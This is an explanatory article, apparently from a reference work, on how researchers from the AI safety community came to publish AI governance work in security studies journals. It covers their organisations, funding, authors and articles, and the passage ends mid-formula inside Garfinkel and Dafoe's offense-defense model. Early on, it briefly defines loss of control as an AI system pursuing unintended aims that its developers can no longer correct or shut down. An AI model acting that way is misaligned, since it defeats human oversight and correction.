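# How AI governance researchers from the AI safety community came to publish in security studies journals

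## The AI safety community and the security studies journals

International relations (IR) is the branch of political science that studies relations between states. Security studies is the part of IR concerned with war, force, arms and threats to states, and it has its own journals, several of them decades old. From 2019 on, these journals published a small number of articles on artificial intelligence (AI) by members of the AI safety community, the network of researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Security studies journals were an unusual place for this community to publish. The authors worked mostly in AI governance, the study of the institutions, rules and politics that shape how people build and use AI.

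The community sorts its worries roughly by how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do deliberate damage, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. In an accident, a system causes harm that nobody intended. The worst kind of accident is loss of control, in which a system that outperforms people at most tasks pursues aims its developers never meant it to have, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. In 2019 the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that a list of misuses and accidents omits what they called structural risk. According to a summary of the argument by GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe then directed, AI could shift political and economic structures in ways that push even well-intentioned and competent decision-makers towards risky choices. The clearest example is a race between developers,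 in which each firm or state would rather test its systems for longer but releases them early because it expects the others to.

That last problem is familiar to IR scholars, who have studied arms races for generations. They have also studied the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too. Loss of control has no such close counterpart in the field. The nearest is probably the work on accidents with nuclear weapons.

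### The organisations

Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, while an associate professor at Oxford. GovAI describes itself as the successor to two older research groups, one at Yale (2016) and one at Oxford (2017). It was based at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied humanity's long-term prospects and closed in 2024. At the end of 2018, GovAI had only five full-time researchers, plus affiliates at other universities.

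In its report for 2018, GovAI mentioned a £13.3 million award from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds much of the community's work, but the award was for the whole of FHI, so GovAI's share was smaller. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described a donation of "up to" that amount, with £6 million committed at the start, and called it the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a slightly higher maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, of which $12,250,810 was firm and the rest depended on hiring. The grant covered biosecurity and general research on the long-run future as well as AI, and its largest parts went to a training programme and to staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The other grants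 GovAI reported that year were far smaller: $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and a part in a $250,000 project with the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role. GovAI explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of the community posts, that its status as an Oxford centre depended on a dual appointment, which the university would not allow. It became an independent nonprofit. A reader asked how a body co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, and the reply was that people with a clear conflict of interest would stand aside from the decision concerned. Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, was acting director at the relaunch and still leads GovAI. Its early funding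 was modest. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* records nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 and over $600,000 from another philanthropic body, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. GovAI (2026) reported spending $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the year before, with 40 full-time staff and a new office in London.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a Washington think tank inside Georgetown University's school of foreign service. Open Philanthropy launched it in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. The founding staff included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology and a lawyer who had spent 15 years as a military appeals judge.

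Before CSET had published anything, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explained the safety concern behind the grant partly in security terms. It argued that national security officials focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could feed an arms race or tempt a state into a "use it or lose it" first strike. It suggested that better advice might make officials more careful. Open Philanthropy also saw a risk that the grant might bring on regulation too early by drawing the security world's attention to AI.

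Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought the total to about $102 million, and CSET announced that its funding had passed $100 million. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the band above $10 million in CSET's *Funding Policy*. The next band down includes the Hewlett Foundation, whose grant for research on AI and cybersecurity came in two parts and totalled $5 million. CSET takes its research questions partly from policymakers and partly from its own staff. The label "AI safety community" therefore fits its founding grant and some of its people better than it fits the whole institution. Helen Toner is one example of the overlap in people. She went from Open Philanthropy to CSET's founding team, later led the centre on an interim basis, and also sits on GovAI's board.

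Two university centres belong to the same network. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge works on threats to the survival of civilisation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led its establishment between 2013 and 2015, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The IR scholar Robert Trager and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne lead the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford. In 2025 the initiative received about £4.25 million over four years for a technical research programme, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

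### How the community usually publishes

This community does not usually write for international relations journals. GovAI's report for 2018 describes ten pieces of research. Three are reports that GovAI and FHI published themselves, two are working papers (manuscripts released before or without peer review), two are chapters in collections, and one is a reading list. The other two are journal articles, one in a computer science journal and one in *Futures*, a journal about long-range forecasting and planning.

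The pattern continued in 2019, when GovAI counted nine academic publications. Six were papers for a single computer science conference on AI, ethics and society, and one was in a security studies journal. GovAI added a note for outsiders that conferences are a standard place to publish in computer science. The note was needed because political scientists treat conference papers as drafts to be developed into journal submissions.

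Blog and forum posts carry more weight in this community than an outsider might expect. In 2020 Dafoe used the Effective Altruism Forum to explain why people should work on AI governance and how the work might do some good. According to GovAI's annual report, it was the forum's most highly voted post that month. A forum post can appear on the day its author finishes it, and people who disagree can reply below it under their own names or pseudonyms. The annual report also lists opinion articles, podcast interviews and a response to a European Commission consultation alongside the academic work. Under "Other Academic Publications", it includes several international relations articles by Dafoe and others on subjects unrelated to AI, such as provocation between states and the relationship between women's suffrage and peace.

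The preference for quick formats has, if anything, grown stronger. In its 2024 report, GovAI said its researchers had written or contributed to more than 60 outputs. It singled out *Science*, the legal and security website *Lawfare* and two computer science conferences as places where these appeared, but named no security studies journal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* list is similar. Its roughly fifty items since July 2023 include policy papers on summits and standards and technical papers on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. One of the few items from the IR tradition is a study of international technology races, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

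### The journals and what their referees want

That journal, which dates from 1957, is the oldest of the five that matter here and favours mathematical models, statistics and experiments. The *Journal of Strategic Studies*, founded in 1978, is closer to military history and the study of how force serves policy. *Contemporary Security Policy* began in 1980 as *Arms Control* and still publishes work on that subject. *Security Studies*, which started in 1991, is known for articles, often long, that test theoretical arguments on historical cases. The British International Studies Association launched the youngest, the *European Journal of International Security*, in 2016, and it publishes work that takes a wide range of approaches.

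An important subject is not enough to get an article into any of these journals. Referees, the scholars who assess submissions, look first for a puzzle, meaning a fact or pattern that existing research explains badly or not at all. The author has to show familiarity with that research before claiming to improve on it. Referees then look for a theory, a causal claim general enough to apply beyond the case being studied. The author works out what the evidence should look like if the theory is true, then checks this against historical cases or data.

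The hardest demand to meet is usually that authors address rival explanations. For example, an author might claim that states buy a new weapon because they fear an enemy, but armed services also lobby for weapons they like, and governments buy some weapons for prestige. A purchase that follows an enemy's purchase is consistent with all three explanations. The author needs evidence that would be expected if fear drove the purchase but not if lobbying or prestige did, such as cabinet minutes showing that ministers overruled an air force that did not want the aircraft.

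Someone writing about advanced AI in 2019 would have found it hard to meet these standards. A historian of strategy can use archives, but there were no archives or cases on machines more capable than people, so the author had to borrow evidence from older technologies or reason from a model. Either choice favours questions that evidence from engines, aircraft and software can help to answer.

A think-tank report has to meet different requirements from a journal article. In September 2025 CSET published a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military, tracing the role of commercial firms alongside traditional state-owned contractors. According to CSET (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* covered it as an exclusive, the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China gave the main speech at a conference based partly on the report, and the findings contributed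 to congressional oversight of chip exports. To be useful in this way, the report needed new facts and a clear finding, and it had to come out while Congress was still interested in the subject.

An author who took the same contracts to *Security Studies* would have to say what the contracts explain. Perhaps existing theory predicts that armies buy from suppliers they already know, but the Chinese army often bought from new ones. The author would then have to explain why, probably by comparing China with another country, and answer sceptics who think the newcomers were simply cheaper. The 3,000 contracts would be only one part of the evidence, and the article might well appear after Congress had turned to other issues.

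### Anonymous review, revision and special issues

Review at these journals is normally anonymous in both directions, so authors remove their names and affiliations from the manuscript and never learn who the referees are. An editor reads each submission first and rejects many immediately. The rest go to two or three unpaid referees, whose reports can run to several pages. Journals rarely accept an article at this stage. A good outcome is an invitation to "revise and resubmit", which does not guarantee acceptance. The author then rewrites the article and attaches a memorandum answering each criticism, and the same referees often read the new version. The process usually takes more than a year from first submission to print.

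Peer review is less anonymous than it sounds. GovAI listed Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper on attack and defence as a manuscript in its 2018 report, the year before the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published it, so a referee could have found their names with a web search. Listing manuscripts publicly before publication is common in political science, and editors mostly tolerate it.

Besides pointing out mistakes, referees ask authors to engage with the literature the referees know, and authors tend to shorten or cut passages that two referees find speculative. The printed text therefore results partly from bargaining between people who may disagree about what is important. It is a good guide to what an author could defend before specialists, but a much worse guide to what the author cared about most. Working papers and forum posts by the same person can reveal more about that.

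Some articles reach journals through special issues. Guest editors propose a theme to the journal, invite contributors or put out a call, and often gather them at a workshop to criticise one another's drafts. Referees still review the papers, but the agreed theme already establishes that the subject belongs in the journal, which is otherwise one of the first things a newcomer has to prove. Garfinkel and Dafoe's article appeared in a 2019 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on emerging technologies and strategic stability, the condition in which no state sees an advantage in striking first.

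## Who wrote the articles, and with whom

Dafoe was not an outsider to security studies when he and Garfinkel published *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) in a journal of military strategy, and most later authors weren't either. A reader could easily take both for philosophers from outside the field, because the article gives the Future of Humanity Institute as their only affiliation and an email address at Oxford's philosophy faculty for correspondence.

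An outsider to a field, in the strict sense, has no training in it, has never held a post in it and has not published in its journals. Hardly anyone covered here meets all three conditions. An IR scholar who takes up a question because of a fear about AI that most colleagues do not share is not an outsider for that reason.

### Training and earlier work

Dafoe studied war for years before he directed GovAI. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2012 with a dissertation called *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, and IGCC's *Allan Dafoe* records a 2010–11 fellowship at that institute, which supports research on conflict across the University of California. His own list of publications includes a 2011 article in the *American Journal of Political Science* on statistical objections to the claim that democracies do not fight each other. By the end of 2018 he had also published in *International Studies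 Quarterly*, *World Politics* and the *Journal of Peace Research*. The earliest item on the list about AI is a 2016 magazine article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which argues that experts do worry about existential risk from AI. When Dafoe moved towards AI, he already knew what referees in political science would ask for.

Jeffrey Ding is harder to classify, because he trained in the field and worked for the AI safety community at the same time. According to his CSET staff biography, *Jeff Ding*, he was a research fellow there, GovAI's lead on China, and a Rhodes Scholar reading for a doctorate in IR at Oxford. Earlier he had worked at the US State Department and Hong Kong's Legislative Council. He first became known for work to which IR departments would give little weight, namely *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report for FHI, and ChinAI, a newsletter that had over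 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019, according to GovAI. He had testified to Congress before he had a peer-reviewed article. But a doctorate in IR prepares students to submit to journals like *Security Studies*, so Ding's first article is better evidence of a normal start in IR than of an entry from outside.

Garfinkel was closer to an outsider. The philosophy address reflects where Oxford had put FHI and is little evidence of his training. GovAI counted him among the doctoral students who joined in 2019, so he too was partly inside a university by then. But he had no earlier record in security studies, and most of his other writing from the time appeared outside the field. In 2020, GovAI reported, he posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether economic history points to explosive growth. He also argued in a podcast that the classic case for AI accidents relied on vague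 abstractions and toy thought experiments, though he still thought the work valuable.

Matthijs Maas, a GovAI research affiliate, was writing a doctorate in law at Copenhagen when he published a sole-authored article on arms control for military AI in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2019. He is a more interesting example than Dafoe or Ding of how researchers got into security studies journals, because he had neither the backing of an IR department nor a senior co-author from one.

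Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart moved in the opposite direction, from IR scholarship to AI governance. Trager was at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Barnhart was at Wesleyan University and later at another University of California campus. They visited GovAI in 2019 and became visiting senior researchers there in 2020.

IR had also begun to discuss AI without help from the AI safety community. In May 2018, more than a year before Garfinkel and Dafoe's article, the *Texas National Security Review* published Horowitz (2018), *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power*. Michael Horowitz was then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and had written a book on how military innovations spread. He compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and argued that it was too general to treat as a weapon like a missile or a tank.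 Ding and Dafoe later based a whole article on the electricity comparison, but disagreed with Horowitz about its implications.

Horowitz also wrote for the 2019 special issue. His article, "When Speed Kills", has the same title as a talk he gave that year at a GovAI event in Oxford. The talk may have led to an invitation for Garfinkel and Dafoe to contribute to the issue, but it could just as easily have come out of the issue, and neither event explains how they came to contribute.

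Fellow scholars treated Garfinkel and Dafoe's article as ordinary work. Ryan Grauer of the University of Pittsburgh assessed the special issue in *Article Review 137* (2020) for H-Diplo, an online forum where historians and political scientists review each other's research. He discussed Garfinkel and Dafoe first among the contributors and did not remark on where they worked. He wrote that they seemed not to define strategic stability, the subject of the issue, and asked how their model would change if leaders misjudged who had the advantage. IR scholars often make both criticisms of each other's formal models. Routledge later reissued the collection as a book.

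### Research on war and public opinion

GovAI's report for 2020 includes three IR and political science articles unrelated to AI. They show what kind of scholarship Dafoe and his collaborators could do on other subjects.

The best known is "The Suffragist Peace", which Barnhart, Trager, Dafoe and Elizabeth Saunders of Georgetown University published in *International Organization*, one of the leading IR journals. Scholars have long tried to explain why democracies very rarely go to war with one another, crediting elections, shared values and trade, among other things. Barnhart and her co-authors proposed that votes for women are an essential part of the explanation.

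Barnhart, Dafoe and colleagues began by pooling many survey experiments and comparing the answers of women and men. In a typical experiment, respondents read about an invented international crisis and say whether they approve of the leader's actions, which the researchers vary. *The Suffragist Peace* (2018), the working paper behind the article, reports that women preferred the more peaceful option at each step towards war. They approved less of using force and of driving a hard bargain, and were more willing to accept substantial concessions to keep the peace.

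IR scholars use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by making a threat and then backing down, compared with staying out of the dispute altogether. Women imposed higher audience costs than men. Barnhart and colleagues found that this was because women think so well of leaders who stay out, not because they want leaders to carry out their threats. Once a leader has made a threat, women would still rather see a retreat than a war, and most of those who disapprove of the leader do so because the threat was aggressive.

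The authors then turned to data on conflicts between countries. They concluded that where women can vote, and democratic institutions give the vote some force, democracies are more peaceful both towards each other and in general. This second step is harder to establish than the first because many countries enfranchised women in decades when two world wars and the rise of large alliances were also transforming international politics. A historical correlation could therefore have many other explanations. The survey results help because they supply a mechanism that researchers can observe directly.

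The working paper dates from July 2018, two years before Barnhart and Trager took up their GovAI titles. Trager and Dafoe also published an article with Andrew Bertoli in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2019, about whether a change of governing party affects a country's involvement in conflict. So GovAI's visitor programme did not create this partnership, and Dafoe probably got existing collaborators interested in AI governance. Barnhart and Trager later wrote a book based on the published version of the working paper, and the American Political Science Association's review of the book, *Suffragist Peace* (2024), appeared under international relations.

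"Coercion and Provocation", in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is by Dafoe, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University and Baobao Zhang, a political scientist who worked with GovAI. A state that threatens or attacks another usually hopes to frighten it into giving way, but sometimes the target becomes angrier and more determined. The authors call this provocation. They reviewed apparent cases from history and proposed that the cause is concern for reputation and honour, because a government insulted in public feels that it has to respond.

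Testing for provocation is difficult. Respondents who want to fight harder after reading about an attack by a foreign navy may feel provoked, but they may also have concluded that the foreign state is more dangerous than they had thought, and be acting out of calculation rather than anger. Dafoe, Zhang and Devin Caughey had published a methods article on this difficulty in 2018. Changing one fact in a scenario also changes what people assume about the facts it leaves out. The scenarios in the provocation experiments therefore had to vary the attack between groups while keeping beliefs about the attacker as similar as possible. The results showed that provocation does occur. A survey of individuals cannot reproduce how a government makes decisions in a crisis, but the design deals with the most obvious alternative explanation.

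Dafoe wrote the third article, published in the *Journal of Politics*, with Matthew Cebul of the University of Michigan and Nuno Monteiro of Yale. It studied a neglected part of coercion, the promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. A threat works only if the other side believes that promise, and a very powerful or aggressive state may struggle to make it believable. The three tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about a hypothetical dispute with China.

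This research required familiarity with deterrence, reputation and crisis bargaining, but not a view about advanced AI. Referees at security journals expect that familiarity from anyone who writes about competition between states, and an author coming from computer science would have needed years to acquire it.

### CSET and the journals

Several people in GovAI's circle went to work at CSET, and GovAI's reports for 2019 and 2020 list some of their work. Remco Zwetsloot co-wrote CSET reports on keeping foreign AI researchers in the United States, on the American AI workforce and on chipmaking specialists. Carrick Flynn co-wrote one on whether large stores of data give an army an advantage. Helen Toner and Roxanne Heston prepared a privacy proposal for the Day One Project, which collects policy ideas for incoming administrations. All of these were for officials, and none was a journal article.

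While at CSET, Zwetsloot published an article with Dafoe and Cebul on reputations for resolve in an IR journal, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, in 2021. It examines how leaders in a crisis reason about what the other side believes. The article is part of Dafoe's research on reputation and is not directly connected to CSET's programme. The author note on Ding's first *Security Studies* article lists Oxford, GovAI and Stanford University, but not CSET.

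These lists cover only people with ties to GovAI, so they don't represent the whole centre, which has dozens of analysts. But they are consistent with its purpose of advising officials.

The clearest example of overlap between CSET and the IR journals is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn that *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. It concerns automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion, the habit of dismissing it too readily. An officer who uses software to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones could make either mistake, and people might die because of it.

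Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and registered their predictions before collecting the data. The respondents identified aircraft in a simulated security task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did how competent the adviser was said to be.

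The finding is uncomfortable for armed forces, since a short training course might move people from the first group into the second. But the study sampled the general public. Officers follow procedures, work with colleagues and answer for their errors, so the exact shape of the curve may not apply to them.

Kahn had moved from the Council on Foreign Relations to CSET by the time the article appeared, but had started working with Horowitz before that. They co-wrote a 2021 survey of machine learning researchers with Dafoe, Zhang and others from GovAI. It would therefore be a stretch to credit CSET with the experiment.

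### The articles from 2019 to 2026

Ding and Dafoe wrote the other two joint articles by GovAI members. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021) is about which technologies deserve the attention of a country's leaders, and *Engines of power* (2023) is about what the military history of electricity suggests about AI. Ding's research page lists five more peer-reviewed articles that he wrote without Dafoe.

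The table below lists the articles on AI or another powerful technology that appeared in peer-reviewed journals of IR, security or international political economy. At least one author of each article had held a post or formal affiliation at GovAI, CSET or the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by the time it was published. The table excludes the work on suffrage and provocation because of its subject.

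| Year | Journal | Authors | Affiliation at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Garfinkel and Dafoe | FHI, Oxford | Attack, defence and growing investment |
| 2019 | *Contemporary Security Policy* | Maas | Copenhagen; GovAI affiliate | Arms control for military AI |
| 2021 | *Security Studies* | Ding and Dafoe | Oxford and GovAI (both) | What makes a technology strategic |
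| 2023 | *European Journal of International Security* | Ding and Dafoe | George Washington University; DeepMind and GovAI | Electricity, AI and military power |
| 2023 | *Review of International Political Economy* | Ding | George Washington University | China's capacity to spread new technology |
| 2023 | *Journal of Conflict Resolution* | Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Trager) | Risk in international technology races |
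| 2024 | *International Studies Quarterly* | Ding | George Washington University | Technological revolutions and the rise of great powers |
| 2024 | *European Journal of International Relations* | Ding | George Washington University | Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals |
| 2024 | *Texas National Security Review* | Ding | George Washington University | Software and military accidents |
| 2024 | *International Studies Quarterly* | MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe | GovAI (Garfinkel); Google DeepMind (Dafoe) | Competition, technology and how states organise themselves |
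| 2024 | *International Studies Quarterly* | Horowitz and Kahn | University of Pennsylvania; CSET | Trust in AI advice |
| 2026 | *Review of International Political Economy* | Ding and Li | George Washington University (Ding) | Industry associations and safety in China |

Only twelve articles appeared in eight years, and Ding or Dafoe wrote or co-wrote nine of them. Ding wrote five of the twelve as a professor at George Washington University, after he had left the community's organisations, so requiring a current affiliation would reduce the total to seven. Including those five helps show what happened to a researcher whom GovAI had helped to train, but they are poor evidence of GovAI's own output. Several of them deal with accidents and safety.

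The total is a minimum because it rests mainly on the authors' own publication lists and GovAI's annual reports. These would miss an article by a CSET analyst who had no link to GovAI, and coverage is thinnest for 2025 and 2026. Ding also had two manuscripts at the revise-and-resubmit stage. One of them, on how far China has merged its civilian and defence industries, was at *Security Studies*.

Some exclusions are debatable. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (*Global Policy*, 2019) argues that some future technology could devastate civilisation by default unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom is a philosopher and fits the strict definition of an outsider better than anyone in the table, but the paper is left out because the journal addresses policymakers of all kinds and the argument covers technology in general. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs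 of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) clearly belongs to security studies, since it deals with arms levels and the decision to attack, but Dafoe lists no journal for it, so it is not counted here.

More recently, in *AI Oases*, Mulani (2025) presented a report written with Kristina Fort on the AI ambitions of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and what the United States should do about them. The journal version, published in 2026, opens with Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, two of the best-known theorists of power politics in IR, then turns to data centres, investment funds and a long set of recommendations to Washington. The theory introduces the subject, but the authors do not test it. Neither author held a post at any of the three organisations in the counting rule, so the article is not in the table.

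### Students, co-authors and readers

Dafoe wrote the 2019 and 2021 articles with doctoral students, whose names come first. Political scientists often list authors alphabetically, which would have put Dafoe ahead of both Garfinkel and Ding. The students were also the corresponding authors. They seem to have done most of the work, with Dafoe as the partner who knew the field.

Ding and Dafoe's relationship had changed by the time they submitted *Engines of power*. Dafoe had moved to DeepMind, and Ding, who thanked Stanford for a postdoctoral fellowship, became a professor before the paper was published. The title page shows that the journal received the manuscript on 11 February 2022 and accepted it on 2 December, which is quick for this kind of journal. The published paper lists their affiliations as a politics department and an AI company, so readers could see that one author worked for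 a firm with an interest in the subject.

Senior IR scholars co-wrote papers with people from GovAI, but mostly on subjects other than AI. Saunders, Monteiro and Jessica Weiss, an expert on Chinese foreign policy, wrote with Dafoe about war and public opinion. Horowitz's papers on AI with GovAI were surveys of machine learning researchers, published in a computer science journal and at a conference. Only two articles in the table, Trager's study of technology races and Horowitz's experiment with Kahn, pair an established IR professor other than Dafoe with less senior colleagues.

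In the acknowledgements of the 2021 article, Ding and Dafoe thanked a long list of readers, "especially Duncan Snidal and Steven Weber". Snidal was a professor of IR at Oxford and Weber a political scientist at Berkeley, where Dafoe had studied. The list also includes Monteiro; Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy; Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who had worked together at OpenAI; and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. They had presented the paper at Oxford's research colloquium in IR and at GovAI's own seminar. Presenting at both exposes a draft to people who ask what it adds to the literature on economic statecraft and to people who ask why it matters if machines become far more capable.

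An acknowledgement is weak evidence of anything more than a conversation, because scholars also thank people who disagreed with them, and those people don't have to approve the final text. The 2023 article thanks Snidal again, but that year he also co-wrote a working paper on international institutions for advanced AI with Barnhart, Trager, Dafoe, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the established political scientists Margaret Levi and Allison Carnegie. The community's most impressive group of senior scholars on AI appeared on this paper, which it released without waiting for a journal.

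Anonymous referees also contributed to the articles. One prompted the 2021 article's footnote about states that value economic and military power unequally. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe credit a referee with insights on one of the main conclusions, that a broad technology can entrench the advantage of leading countries.

Writing with a senior co-author may have helped some of these researchers publish, but it is unclear how much. If anonymous review works as intended, a well-known name does not persuade referees, though a senior co-author can still help by knowing which arguments a journal will consider new or which objections will lead it to reject a paper. Ding's record is the best test available. He wrote his first two peer-reviewed articles with Dafoe and his next four alone, in four different journals. By 2023 he did not need a co-author, but he also had an Oxford doctorate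 and a job in a political science department, so the effect of the partnership cannot be separated from that of ordinary training in IR. Garfinkel's record does not allow the same comparison because he wrote both of his articles in the table with Dafoe. Maas published alone, which counts against the idea that an outsider needed a sponsor.

The authors were mostly insiders already, and Dafoe's role resembled that of any supervisor who publishes with students. A submission from someone without that background would be a harder test of the journals' openness. Machine learning researchers and philosophers make up much of the AI safety community, but the well-known ones are absent from the table. Journals may have rejected them, but it is at least as likely that they never submitted anything. A computer scientist gains little from an article in *Security Studies* and can submit to conferences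 that decide within months.

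## The offense-defense balance: a formal model in the Journal of Strategic Studies

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack. Scholars first applied the idea to armies seizing territory and later to other kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks. Its importance in security studies owes much to Robert Jervis, who connected it to the security dilemma in 1978. When attacking is easy, a state has more to fear from its neighbours' weapons and more reason to strike first, whereas easy defense lets it protect itself without alarming them much. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, listed ten ways easy conquest makes war more likely, and tested the theory on ancient China and on Europe and the United States since 1789.

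Researchers need a way to measure the offense-defense balance. Jervis suggested comparing what each side gets for its spending on attack and defence, or asking how much a state gains by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the advantage of moving first is a separate subject. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree, so they use spending. Sean Lynn-Jones had defined the balance in 1995 as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's that the attacker needs to win. If it takes $3 million to defeat a state that has spent $1 million on its defence, the balance is 3:1.

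If the defender spends $2 million instead, the attacker needs $6 million under Lynn-Jones's definition, because the ratio stays the same however much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe saw no reason to assume that. Glaser and Kaufmann had avoided the assumption by comparing the attacker's costs with the cost of the defender's deployed forces, so their ratio could change as the defender's army grew. But they did not point this out, and most theorists continued to treat the balance as a fixed property of an era and its technology.

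A border wall shows why the level of spending might matter. A wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, which an attacker can go round. The closest real example is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border but did not extend to the border with Belgium. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that cost was one reason for the gap, and think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. The example is loose, since France also had diplomatic reasons not to leave Belgium outside the fortifications.

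### Putting the balance into a formula

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition and conflict. It gives the success that an attacker can expect on average if the attacker invests A and the defender invests D:

E[S] = F(A, D)

S can be any sensible measure of success, such as the area of land captured, its economic value, or 1 for a victory and 0 for a defeat. A and D can be sums of money, military capabilities such as armoured divisions, or the welfare a state gives up by paying for them. The older definitions assumed that a given investment either produces victory or does not, so they poorly fit an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure by hacking, which can partly succeed.

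They then define two measures of the balance. For ratio-for-success, one chooses a level of success, S*, and finds the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect to achieve it. The measure is the defender's investment divided by that amount:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A larger number means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. Success-from-a-ratio instead measures how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of spending. If the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker, the measure is F(D/R*, D).

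Both measures depend on D. Garfinkel and Dafoe speak of offensive scaling if the measure rises as D grows, and defensive scaling if it falls. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

### Searching for software flaws

The simpler of their two main models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that developers and users do not know about and so have not fixed. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, exploited four in Windows. In the model, an attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender, meaning everyone with an interest in fixing the software taken together, has missed.

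Suppose a system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average until none are left. The two sides search independently, so finding a flaw does not make the other side any more or less likely to find it. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is then:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

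| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Neither side gains on the other in this table, but the attacker's prospects improve and then fall sharply. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later the defender has found so many that it already knows about most of the flaws the attacker finds.

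Ratio-for-success has the same shape. The attacker has to invest 1.25 to expect one zero-day against a defender who invests 2, or about 63% of the defender's effort. The attacker needs 2 against a defender who invests 5, which is 40%, and 5 against a defender who invests 8, which is about 63% again. If the defender invests 10, no amount of effort by the attacker is enough.

The model also helps explain an older disagreement about whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find and fix, so defenders' searches hardly hurt them. A large study of zero-days by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later supported his claim that the two sides rarely find the same flaws, though not conclusively. Suppose a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100. The attacker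 keeps 99 of them, so Rescorla is right in practice. But if each side finds 9,000, the attacker keeps only 900 of them. Both sides would have to increase their effort fiftyfold, from 100 flaws found to 5,000, before further growth began to help the defender. How long growth keeps helping the attacker therefore depends heavily on N, the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for any large program.

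### Breaking through a defended border

The other main model concerns ground invasions and builds on an older idea. In 1960 the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front, or an attacker can concentrate on a weak point and break through. John Mearsheimer and others used this argument during the Cold War to estimate how many troops NATO needed against a Soviet invasion. In 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a model with several dozen parameters, in which larger forces help the attacker when force levels are low and the defender when they are high. Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted a model simple enough to show why the advantage shifts.

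The front consists of N points. An attacker has to outnumber the defender locally to get through, because troops who advance are more exposed than troops behind cover. A traditional rule of thumb puts the necessary ratio at three to one. There is also a limit, M, on how many troops can usefully crowd into one place before they get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. The defender does not know where the blow will fall and so spreads its forces evenly. The attacker packs as many points as possible up to the limit. If B is the ratio needed to break through and aᵢ is the attacking force at point i, the expected size of the force that gets through is:
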